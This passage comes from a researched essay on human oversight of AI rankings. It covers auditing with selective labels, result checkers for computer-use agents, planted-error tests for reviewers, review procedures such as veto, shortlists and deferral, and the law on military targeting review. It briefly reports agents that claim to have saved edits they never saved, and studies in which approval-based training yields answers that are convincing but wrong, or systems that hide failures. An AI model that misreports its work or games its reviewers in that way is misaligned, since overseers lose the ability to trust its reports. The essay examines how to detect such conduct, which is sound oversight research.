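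This is a good use of an expert's time, because six records are few enough to study closely and the questions were medical. But only one specialist took part, and nobody knew the policy's true value, so the study does not show that the corrections made the estimate more accurate. Checking the influence of one step at a time can also miss an error that many records share, such as a monitor that always reads too low.

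### Options that nobody tried

Once the drone is in use, the auditor learns what was in the buildings it searched but seldom what was in the others. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have committed a crime or missed his court date. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that some outcomes of calls about child maltreatment, such as placement in foster care, become known only for calls that staff decide to investigate. In medicine the problem has an older name, verification bias, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983 on diagnostic tests whose results doctors confirm only in some patients.

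The drone's labels are selective because it records how many people are in a building only if it flies there. If it overrates a building, it flies there and finds fewer people than it forecast. But if it underrates buildings with metal roofs because the metal hides body heat, it never flies to them, so the records contain no sign of the mistake.

Retraining on such records can make things worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which a model, once in use, accepts only one type of case, and all of those cases turn out well. Training on the accepted cases alone then pushes the model's single parameter to its maximum value, because the data contain no failures.

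In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that the standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even if the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. One reason may be that μ in the weighting formula is zero for a kind of option that nobody ever chose. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses the further problem that a decision-maker, such as a judge, may have acted on information missing from the records.

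The most direct remedy is to try some low-ranked options. If the drone chose among its four buildings at random on 8% of flights, each building would have at least a 2% chance of being searched. These searches would eventually reveal the metal-roof mistake, and the known probabilities would make later off-policy estimates possible. By the drone's own scores, a random flight averages 3.2, compared with 4.5 for its usual choice, so the random flights would lower the overall average by about 0.1 per flight.

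For a rescue service, even that may be too much, because a random flight can leave people waiting. The service could limit the random choice to buildings with similar scores, or send someone to look at a sample of the unsearched buildings later. In military targeting, nobody should attack a low-ranked target to test its score. Analysts could instead gather further intelligence on a random sample of all candidates, including those they had rejected. This would also provide the examples of non-targets that the Gospel's training data reportedly lacked.

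### How many checks are enough

If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. This is because the probability of finding no errors is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, where p is the true error rate, and this probability is 5% when p is about 1%. When n checks find no errors, the limit is roughly 3/n, so ruling out an error rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks without an error. One error in 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

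Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many decisions the system makes and how much harm an error causes. At 1,000 recommendations an hour, the rate a US official claimed for Maven, up to ten an hour would be wrong.

The limit on the error rate applies only to the set of decisions the auditor sampled from. If 15 of the 300 sampled decisions involved smoky buildings, finding no errors among them shows only that the error rate for smoky buildings is below about 18%. A sample from a town of brick houses is weak evidence about the error rate in a town of metal roofs, and the auditor needs a new sample for each new version of the model. In war, an opponent who learns what triggers a rare error can make it happen often.

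### Checkers that inspect the result

If each check takes ten minutes, 300 checks take 50 hours. Developers of agents that operate computers have begun to give this work to other software. An agent may report that it has edited a document when it never saved the changes, and its screenshots would look the same whether or not it had saved them. A checker that opens the saved file can detect that the changes are missing.

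Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a checker of this kind, *VeriCUA*, at Google and the University of Hong Kong. After the agent has finished, the checker explores the computer or phone, lists the task's requirements, and inspects the screen, files or databases for evidence on each. It does not count the agent's claim to have finished as proof, and it can decline to judge if the evidence is insufficient. The researchers compared it with a language model that judges from recorded observations, such as screenshots, and with a program that a language model writes for each task.

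| Test environment | Checker | Failed tasks it passed | Successful tasks it passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Android phone | Language model | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| Android phone | Generated program | 16.9% | 84.8% |
| Android phone | VeriCUA | 7.7% | 87.9% |
| Desktop computer | Language model | 27.9% | 75.0% |
| Desktop computer | Generated program | 25.9% | 78.1% |
| Desktop computer | VeriCUA | 13.9% | 71.3% |

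VeriCUA returned no verdict on 18% of the phone tasks and 22% of the desktop tasks, which appear in the table as rejections. On the phone tasks, it made fewer errors of both kinds than the others. On the desktop tasks, some of its advantage came from rejecting tasks more readily, since it also passed fewer successful tasks than the others. A person would still have to review the undecided cases, but that is much less work than checking every task.

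In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a different system with the same name. They trained a small language model to decide what to inspect and when to stop. On desktop tasks, its verdicts matched the true outcome 74% of the time when it saw only the agent's record and 82% when it could request up to two rounds of inspection. Its accuracy was lower on mobile tasks (77.5%) and web tasks (62.8%), neither of which it had trained on. GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the job, also did worst on the web tasks, so they may simply be harder to check. Even so, a developer who knew only the desktop figure would greatly overestimate the checker's accuracy on web tasks.

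Checkers can also achieve low error rates without inspection. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft checker that only reads the recording, and reports that it passes between 1% and 8% of failed tasks, compared with more than 30% for earlier checkers. It compares every screenshot with every requirement and looks separately for unrequested actions, such as buying a warranty along with the product. Rosset and colleagues measured its errors against human labels, whereas Sun and colleagues used programs that test the machine's final state. If the labelers also worked from recordings, they would have missed an unsaved file too, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

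A checker evaluates only the plan an agent carried out, so it provides no evidence about the plans the agent ranked lower. When the task runs on a computer, developers can often restore a saved copy of the starting state and carry out those plans too. This avoids the selective labels problem, as long as all the important effects stay inside the machine.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

An organisation can measure a reviewer's catch rate by planting wrong proposals among the real ones. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, which inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. A baggage screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns at once whether the image was planted. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that at many airports,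 under EU rules, screeners who miss too many planted images must take extra training and pass a test before they resume screening.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They measured reliability, the share of variation in screeners' results that reflects real differences between them. In the earlier years, a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, needed about 100 planted images per screener. By the end it needed 189, when most screeners caught nearly everything and were harder to tell apart. For decisions with consequences for the screener, the researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which needed 214 images on average.

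The results also predicted performance in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose catch rate for planted images was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% better odds of finding the real item. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images. A planted-error test is therefore better for comparing reviewers than for estimating how many real errors they catch.

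One reason may be that some planted images are too easy to recognise. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. About a third had visible flaws or showed unlikely scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images planted among loose items in a tray and 8% for those planted in bags. Planted wrong rankings would have the same problem, because an absurd option at the top of the list would be too easy to notice to test much.

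Planted errors can also improve detection. People tend to miss things that rarely occur. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four laboratory experiments in which students searched for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, adding trials with a planted letter raised the share of real targets found from 68.7% to 74.4%, with no increase in false alarms. However, planting only one of two possible letters did not improve detection of the other. If an organisation plants only underestimated flight risks, its reviewers may get no better at noticing survivors who have been counted twice.

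The results can also show when a reviewer needs a break. *Science Security* (2018), the newsletter of CASRA, a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study of planted images in which detection under a high workload began to fall after ten minutes and fell faster as the shift went on.

An auditor also needs the false-rejection rate. Buser and colleagues could not measure the equivalent in airport screening, false alarms, because their data did not separate false alarms from justified rejections, such as those of bags with too much liquid. An audit of ranking reviewers should include proposals that experts have confirmed as correct and count how many the reviewers stop.

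Testing reviewers with planted errors would also take longer than it does at an airport. If a reviewer sees 50 proposals a day and 3% are planted errors, she needs 67 working days to see 100 of them. Planting more would speed this up but make errors seem more common than they are. The software must block every planted proposal from execution, whatever the reviewer decides.

### What a log must contain

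Most of these tests depend on records that someone started keeping before anything went wrong. An auditor needs at least six things to reconstruct a decision.

| Entry in the log | Reason for keeping it |
| --- | --- |
| Inputs, as the model received them | The auditor can change one fact and rank the options again |
| Full ranking, including rejected options | Low-ranked options can be sampled and checked |
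| Score of every option | Forecasts can be compared with results, and close calls identified |
| Model version | Errors can be traced to a particular update |
| Time the reviewer spent | Hurried approvals become visible |
| Reviewer's action, with any changes | Catch and false-rejection rates can be calculated |

If the system ever picks options at random, the log should include each option's probability of being picked, because off-policy evaluation needs it as μ. The log should also include the screen as the reviewer saw it, which may have shown much less than the model calculated.

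The time entry shows at most how long a reviewer studied a proposal, since one that stayed on the screen for ten minutes may have had ten seconds of attention. Very short times are better evidence of inadequate review, because nobody can study a house in 20 seconds. Such records could settle the dispute about how long Israeli officers spent on each of Lavender's targets.

An auditor can test the log by picking an old decision at random and running the saved inputs through the saved version of the model. If the new ranking differs from the original, the log is missing something that affected the decision.

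## What the reviewer is asked to do, and when

An organisation that wants a person to review a ranking also has to decide what that person does with it. The drone's operator could approve each flight, call the drone back after take-off, pick a building before seeing the scores, choose from a shortlist, or handle only the cases the software passes on to her. These procedures differ in how much time and attention they take and in what happens if she does nothing.

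| Procedure | What the operator does | If she does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | Accepts or refuses the top-ranked building | The drone waits |
| Veto | Calls the drone back within a time limit | The drone searches A |
| Judging first | Picks a building, then sees the ranking and may change her mind | The drone waits |
| Shortlist | Picks one of the buildings on offer | The drone waits |
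| Deferral | Decides only the cases the software passes on | Those cases wait and the rest go ahead |

### Approval, veto and the time allowed

The difference between approval and veto matters most when the operator is busy. Suppose she has time to look at only 60% of 1,000 proposals, 50 of which are wrong. Of those she looks at, she stops 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. With a veto, every proposal she misses goes ahead, so she stops only 18 of the 50 wrong ones. With approval, every proposal she misses lapses, so 38 of the wrong ones don't go ahead, but neither do 437 of the 950 right ones. Few organisations would accept losing almost half of their right proposals, so most would probably press her to decide faster, and an approval she gives without reading has the same effect as a missed veto.

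An operator can also approve an automatic action by accident. A 2026 report by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, describes a case from the Iraq war. After a Patriot air-defence unit shot down an allied Tornado jet, the US Army told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human step. An officer later ordered launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare them, and the system automatically engaged another friendly aircraft. He either did not know or had forgotten that his order would have this effect.

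The same report proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system attacks with lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must react faster would be exempt. ARI argues that people need about three seconds to understand a situation even minimally, and that their understanding keeps improving up to about seven seconds. One of the two studies it cites tested drivers in a laboratory, and a road is a more familiar scene than a possible target. ARI also states that operators with ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot incidents, cannot process and override a recommendation. By that reasoning, the proposed five seconds would also be too short. ARI says the minimum is necessary for oversight but does not guarantee it.

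In five seconds, the drone's operator could notice that A scores only 0.3 higher than B, but could not check the forecasts behind the scores. An Israeli officer reported spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets, which is four times what the rule would require. The rule would also let one person approve 720 proposals an hour. Its main benefit may be that somebody has to justify any fully automatic attack as an exception. An organisation could choose the length of the window by planting errors, giving reviewers different amounts of time, and finding the point beyond which extra time doesn't help them catch more.

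### Judging first

Cognitive forcing functions make people think before they accept advice. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they come from fields such as medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and a rule that doctors must consider another diagnosis before accepting the first.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such features online and analysed the answers of 199 people. Participants saw a photo of a meal and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a low-carbohydrate one with a similar taste. A simulated AI suggested swaps and gave reasons, but in a quarter of the questions it missed the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some participants saw the AI's advice at once, while others had to either answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

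| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient when the AI's advice was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on the same questions. The three forcing features did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging before seeing the advice works better than a pause.

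Overall accuracy hardly changed, so losses on the other questions seem to have offset most of the gain. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 67% of the time with cognitive forcing and 72% without it. If those rates held for an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, cognitive forcing would lower overall accuracy by about four percentage points. This estimate is rough, and the drop from 72% to 67% could be due to chance. Still, when a system makes few errors, having reviewers judge first makes most sense if a wrong approval does far more harm than a wrong rejection.

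Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants into two groups by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing helped both groups find the overlooked ingredient, but only the group that enjoys such thinking more chose the best replacement significantly more often. That group also trusted and liked these designs less than immediate advice. If an organisation lets reviewers choose whether to judge before seeing the AI's advice, few may therefore do so.

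Judging first also improves the records. If the operator picks B before seeing that the software ranks A first, the log records a real disagreement. If she picks A, the log records that she reached the same answer independently, which an ordinary approval cannot show.

### Information without a recommendation

A display can also leave out the ranking and only organise the evidence. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 35 clinicians trained to treat severe injuries. They listened to 12 simulated cases based on real patients at a children's hospital and had to decide, against a countdown, whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In three cases they had no support. In another three, a screen collected the findings as they came in and marked the abnormal ones. In the other six, the screen also showed recommendations at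 the end, a quarter of which were wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with information and recommendations as with no support. With information alone they were 1.26 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the results for the two displays did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not establish that adding recommendations to the information improved decisions.

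The timing of the answers gives further reason to doubt how much the recommendations helped. In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, participants moved on before it appeared. Participants switched to a correct recommendation that contradicted their earlier answer in only 15 of 66 cases, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong recommendation in two of 31. Answers that participants settled before the recommendation was due were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% for the information display, although both screens had shown the same kind of information until then. Chance or differences between the cases may therefore explain part of the benefit.

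Most participants had already made up their minds, so the recommendations worked much like advice given after a first judgement. Mastrianni and colleagues also review earlier experiments in which non-experts stayed closer to whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own, when they had less time. In one experiment, people under time pressure answered faster and with similar accuracy when they received advice before making their first judgement. Judging first may therefore slow the decision in an emergency without improving it.

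For the drone, an information display would show the thermal images, wind and battery needs for all four buildings, with no total. The operator could compare four buildings herself, but not thousands of flight plans. The designers would still influence her by choosing what to show. One surgical resident in the experiment warned that such a display could emphasise the wrong piece of information.

### Choosing from a shortlist

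With a shortlist, the software removes most of the options and the person chooses among the rest. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, built a system that does this with an AI agent's action values. It first rescales them to run from 0 to 1:

scaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The resulting action set contains the top action and every other action for which

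scaled score + W ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε (epsilon) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much choice the person has, and W is a small random boost. With ε = 1 she can choose any action, and with ε = 0 her only option is almost always the action the agent ranks highest. She has to pick something from the set.

The drone's scores of 4.5, 4.2, 2.5 and 1.7 become 1.00 for A, 0.89 for B, 0.29 for C and 0 for D. Without the boost, ε = 0.2 keeps A and B, because only they score at least 0.8. With ε = 0.1, the cut-off rises to 0.9 and only A remains. The boost matters for options just below the cut-off. B misses by only 0.007 when ε = 0.1, so a boost of the size the researchers used would put it on the list about 48% of the time. The boost therefore makes the average outcome change gradually with ε, so the best ε is easier to find. The search method tries the middle of each range of ε, drops ranges that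 do clearly worse and splits the rest in half.

The researchers tested the system on 1,600 people, who each played ten rounds of a wildfire game. The map is a grid of 100 squares, some of them on fire. At each step, the player puts out one burning square, and fire may spread from the others to neighbouring squares. Every square that catches fire counts as a loss of one. The agent was a neural network trained by Q-learning. The system faded out the burning squares the player was not allowed to choose.

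People playing alone did much worse than the agent. With the best shortlist (ε of about 0.1), people earned an average reward 29.65% higher than people playing alone and 2.31% higher than the agent. The rewards count losses, so the first figure means roughly 30% fewer squares caught fire. The gain over the agent is small but statistically significant. It may be slightly overestimated, because the researchers compared about 40 values of ε and picking the best favours lucky results. They reduced this problem by pooling neighbouring values.

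A person choosing from the agent's shortlist can do better than either the person or the agent alone, because the person may know things the agent does not. Straitouri and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has talked to the patient. If the drone's operator hears that the wind at A is dangerous, she can choose B, but she cannot choose a much worse option such as D. She also decides the close calls, such as A against B, where small errors in the scores can reverse the order.

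This depends on a good ranking. The wildfire agent was much better than the players. In the sepsis experiment, the AI was right less often than the 228 doctors, and shortlists hardly helped them.

The method fails when it cuts the right option. Suppose the operator receives a radio message that a school class is trapped in C. With ε = 0.2, C is not on the list, so she cannot send the drone there. C would appear only if ε were above 0.71, and lists that long helped people much less in the game. A "none of these" button would restore her authority, but the experiment did not test one, and she might also use it to reject good lists.

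The rescaling can also produce strange lists, because it depends on the worst option. If the drone considered a fifth building with a score of −10, the scaled scores of C and D would rise to 0.86 and 0.81, and ε = 0.2 would keep all four original buildings on the list. If the four scores were instead 4.5, 4.4, 4.3 and 4.2, the same ε would keep only A, although the buildings are almost equally good. Designers could avoid this by setting the cut-off in units of reward.

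Straitouri and colleagues point out that a well-chosen ε cannot do worse on average than the person or the agent alone, since ε = 1 and ε = 0 are among the possible settings. But finding such an ε takes thousands of trials with a correct measure of the outcome. They also acknowledge testing only one toy task.

### Handling only the cases the system passes on

Learning to defer is a method in which software decides some cases itself and passes the others to an expert. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, credit the original formulation to Madras and colleagues (2018) and the standard version to Mozannar and Sontag (2020). In its ideal form, the software defers a case if

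P(the expert is right about this case) ≥ P(the software's best answer is right)

If the software is 70% sure that a building is occupied, and the operator is right about such buildings 85% of the time, the decision goes to her. For a ranking, the two probabilities would be her chance of picking the best option and the software's.

Deferral can save a lot of work. Suppose the software makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions and refers the 200 decisions it is least sure of to a reviewer, including 35 of the errors. If she stops 60% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones, as before, she would stop 21 wrong decisions and about 17 right ones, compared with 30 and 95 if she reviewed all 1,000. Errors would also make up 17.5% of the decisions she sees instead of 5%, which may help because people tend to miss rare things.

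The other 15 errors never reach her because the software assigned those decisions high confidence. Deferral therefore cannot catch a fault such as counting the same survivors repeatedly, which raises the score without lowering the software's confidence. To find such errors, the organisation would also have to send her a random sample of the decisions the software made on its own.

The standard method also assumes that the expert performs equally well at all times. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading breast X-rays, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If the software had a 78% chance of being right about a healthy case, the radiologist would be the better choice in the early morning and the software in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' system estimates how well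 the expert is performing from her answers on recent cases it passed to her, once somebody has verified them. They report that it outperformed the standard method in tests on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts in those tests were simulated.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models an expert whose accuracy first rises with practice and then falls with fatigue, so each case the software passes on affects how well she will handle the next. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) also accounts for queues, which make passing on a case less worthwhile when the reviewer is already behind. That study's software learns from human feedback only on the cases it defers, which is another form of the selective labels problem.

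A shortlist with a small ε already involves some deferral, because the person has a real choice only when two or more actions score close together. Otherwise the list contains one action, and the software has in effect decided.

### When approvals become training data

Many developers train their systems on people's choices, and a reviewer's approvals are an obvious source of such data. Once developers train on these approvals, each one also affects what the system proposes next. If the reviewer usually approves search flights whose video looks convincing, the system can get more approvals by proposing such flights, whether or not they find more people.

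In 2024, Wen and colleagues trained language models on rewards meant to capture human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to check the answers. The training made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. People accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming tasks. The same year, Lang and colleagues showed mathematically that if reviewers see only part of what happened, such training can favour systems that hide failures or waste effort on making their work look good.

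Approvals can teach the wrong ranking even if the system never exploits the reviewer. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) starts from the fact that some differences are harder to notice than others. People may split almost evenly between two options because the options are about equally good, or because one is much better but seeing why takes careful study. The Bradley–Terry formula treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

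One of Xing's examples has three options with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People compare each pair equally often, but find the difference between the middle and worst options much easier to see. The percentages below are for one version of the example.

| Comparison | True difference | People who choose the better option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best and middle | 1 | 60% |
| Best and worst | 2 | 60% |
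| Middle and worst | 1 | 88% |

The majority picks the better option in every comparison. In the Bradley–Terry formula, 60% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.4 and 88% to a gap of 2.0. The gap between the best and worst options should then be 2.4, but people's choices imply a gap of only 0.4. No set of three scores fits all three gaps, and the closest fit gives the middle option about 1.1, the best about 1.0 and the worst 0. A system trained on these choices would rank the middle option first, and more comparisons of the same kind would not correct the ranking.

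Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes between pairs of chatbots on the website Chatbot Arena. The best-fitting single set of scores left 4.2% of the voting pattern unexplained, compared with 2.5% expected from chance, a statistically significant difference. The misfit is small, and limited attention may not be the cause, since the votes combine different people and questions.

Response times may help to separate close options from options that are hard to compare. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to it and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The response time gave a little information about the size of the difference, but a single choice gave almost none. Judging angles is far simpler than judging a plan,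 so this result only justifies recording review times and testing whether they help.

Developers should not treat an approval made in two seconds the same as one made after ten minutes of checking. Where someone can verify the result, such as the number of people found in building A, the result is better training data than the approval. An organisation should also keep some reviewers' decisions out of the training data. Otherwise, it will have no independent way to tell whether the system is improving or only getting more approvals.

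### Setting limits in advance

People can also review a whole class of actions before the system is in use. For example, the rescue service could allow the drone to fly without approval inside the town boundary, in daylight, below a certain wind speed and away from power lines. A person would have to decide on any other flight. Straitouri and colleagues mention action masking, a standard technique for enforcing such rules, which removes invalid or unsafe actions before an agent chooses. Unlike a shortlist, a mask can follow written rules instead of the learned scores.

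Planners can spend days on such limits, consult specialists and run simulated missions to see what the rules would allow. The limits still apply if the drone loses contact with its operator. ARI recommends a similar review before the military buys an AI system. The developer would have to document the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which tests have shown the system works, its known failures, and the uses for which it is not certified. ARI cites Maven's vision models, which did not work well in Ukraine until developers added images from there.

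Limits work best when they depend on things that the system does not estimate itself. In the earlier example, the software put the flight risk at A at 1.0 when it was 2.0. A rule against flights with a risk above 1.5 would still allow this flight, because the software would apply the rule to its own wrong estimate. A boundary on a map or a wind limit checked against a weather station does not have this weakness. But even a reliable limit only removes options, and the drone still flies to the highest-scored building that remains, with all the errors that selection brings.

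Reviewers who approve limits in advance also cannot foresee everything that will happen within them. Some lawyers argue that limits on place, time and type of target can count as human control over a weapon. Suppose planners approve strikes on an empty factory district in the morning, and families take shelter there in the afternoon. Strikes there would still be within the limits that evening. An approval that expired after an hour would reduce the danger. So would requiring someone to confirm before each strike that the district is still empty, but that person would again need enough time and independent evidence to check.

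## What law requires of human review

A law can require a person to be present when a system makes a decision, to understand what it proposes, or to be able to change the result. Someone can meet one requirement and fail the others. For example, an operator who clicks "accept" on every proposal is present but may not understand the ranking or have permission to refuse it. The main rules that apply to learned rankings differ in which of the three they require, and none sets a minimum share of wrong proposals that a reviewer must catch.

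| Rule | Must a person review each decision? | Must she understand the system? | Must she be able to change the result? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to verify targets in armed conflict | Not stated | Not stated | Attackers must call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military |
| US Directive 3000.09 | No | Trained operators must be able to understand the controls | The design must allow "appropriate" human judgement |
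| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Only for recognising people at a distance, with exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | On request, for many fully automated decisions with serious effects | Not stated, but the person affected can demand an explanation | Yes |

### Verifying a target

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the duty is also customary law, which binds states outside the treaty.

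Many states take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. The duty therefore requires less checking from a commander under rocket fire than from one with a week to prepare. The rule sets no minimum time and does not mention software. But an analyst who doubts a score and has an hour and a drone overhead can still check the target, so approving it on the score alone would probably breach the duty.

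Sari examines when this duty applies if a weapon finds its own targets. In NATO doctrine, selecting a target means narrowing a pool of candidates in stages, using operational and legal criteria, until someone approves a few for attack. A learned ranking can be one of these stages. If software ranks 1,000 candidates and shows an analyst 20, it has excluded 980 before she chooses.

Sari divides verification into four elements. Suppose an operator sends an autonomous weapon to find and attack enemy army trucks inside a ten-kilometre square within the next hour.

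| Element | In the example | Who does it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | Reports on where the trucks are, then images during the flight | People, then the weapon |
| Assessing reliability | Whether the reports are recent and the images clear | People, then the weapon |
| Legal characterisation | Whether trucks of this type are military objectives | People, before launch |
| Individuation | Whether this particular vehicle is one of those trucks | The weapon |

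The duty concerns the actual vehicle attacked, so Sari concludes that the operator cannot fully discharge it at launch. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, suggests that she must complete verification before launch, and holds that nobody may delegate a legal assessment to a machine. The ICRC's view would require her to be confident beforehand that anything in the square matching the target description is a lawful target. In Sari's view, verification continues after launch and the weapon can perform part of it, so fulfilling the duty depends heavily on how well the weapon verifies targets. Neither view requires a person to approve each strike.

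The answer also affects the separate rule against attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. As Sari points out, that rule applies to attacks on military objectives, so an operator who has not fully verified the target at launch cannot finish assessing civilian harm at that point either.

Assessing reliability matters even when a person approves every strike. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) relays technology scholar Kevin Baker's account of a US missile strike on a school in Iran. He argues that Maven listed the building because nobody had updated the database to show that, by 2016, it was no longer part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. If he is right, a reviewer who checked the recommendation against the same database would have found that the two agreed.

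### Directive 3000.09 and Congress

US policy on autonomous weapons is more detailed, but its central phrase is vague. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government explained in a 2018 paper that this does not mean manual control of the weapon, and that people can exercise their judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use it.

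Most of the directive's other requirements apply before an attack. They include realistic testing, controls that trained operators can understand, and a review by senior officials before the military develops or fields certain weapons. The directive also defines semi-autonomous weapons as those meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. This definition depends on who selected the target, not how, so a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if the operator took the top entry from an opaque list.

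The directive's text may change. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told senators in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating". On 5 June, President Trump ordered an updated version within 90 days, by 3 September. Press coverage in mid-September still cited the 2023 version.

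The Pentagon had already revised its separate targeting doctrine in April. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a new chapter on future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. These accounts can both be true, since the official was describing current practice.

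On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The official notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon or its suppliers. Their warning is expert opinion, not new evidence, but it is consistent with experiments in which people approved wrong advice they could not check.

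Several bills would turn parts of the policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), essentially bans the use of AI to apply lethal force without such judgment. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system give them enough data to monitor it. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and collect reports of failures and near misses.

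These requirements would let operators change a result and give auditors something to study, but operators might still not learn why a target was ranked first. It is also unclear what a record of a learned ranking's "logic" would contain. Millions of network parameters would technically qualify but would not help anyone. A log that let an auditor rerun the ranking would be more useful.

A related bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), defines its central term as an ability that a human must have with respect to a weapon system. Requiring that a human be able to intervene is less demanding than requiring a human to check. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026) addresses rankings more directly because it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to "prioritize" or "recommend" targets or courses of action. The House Armed Services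 Committee's defence bill would extend limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

None of these proposals was law by mid-November 2026. A Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, but the House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. As of 17 November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a joint version, and control of both chambers was about to change, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

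### The UN talks and the gap for decision support

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that a group of government experts instead has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

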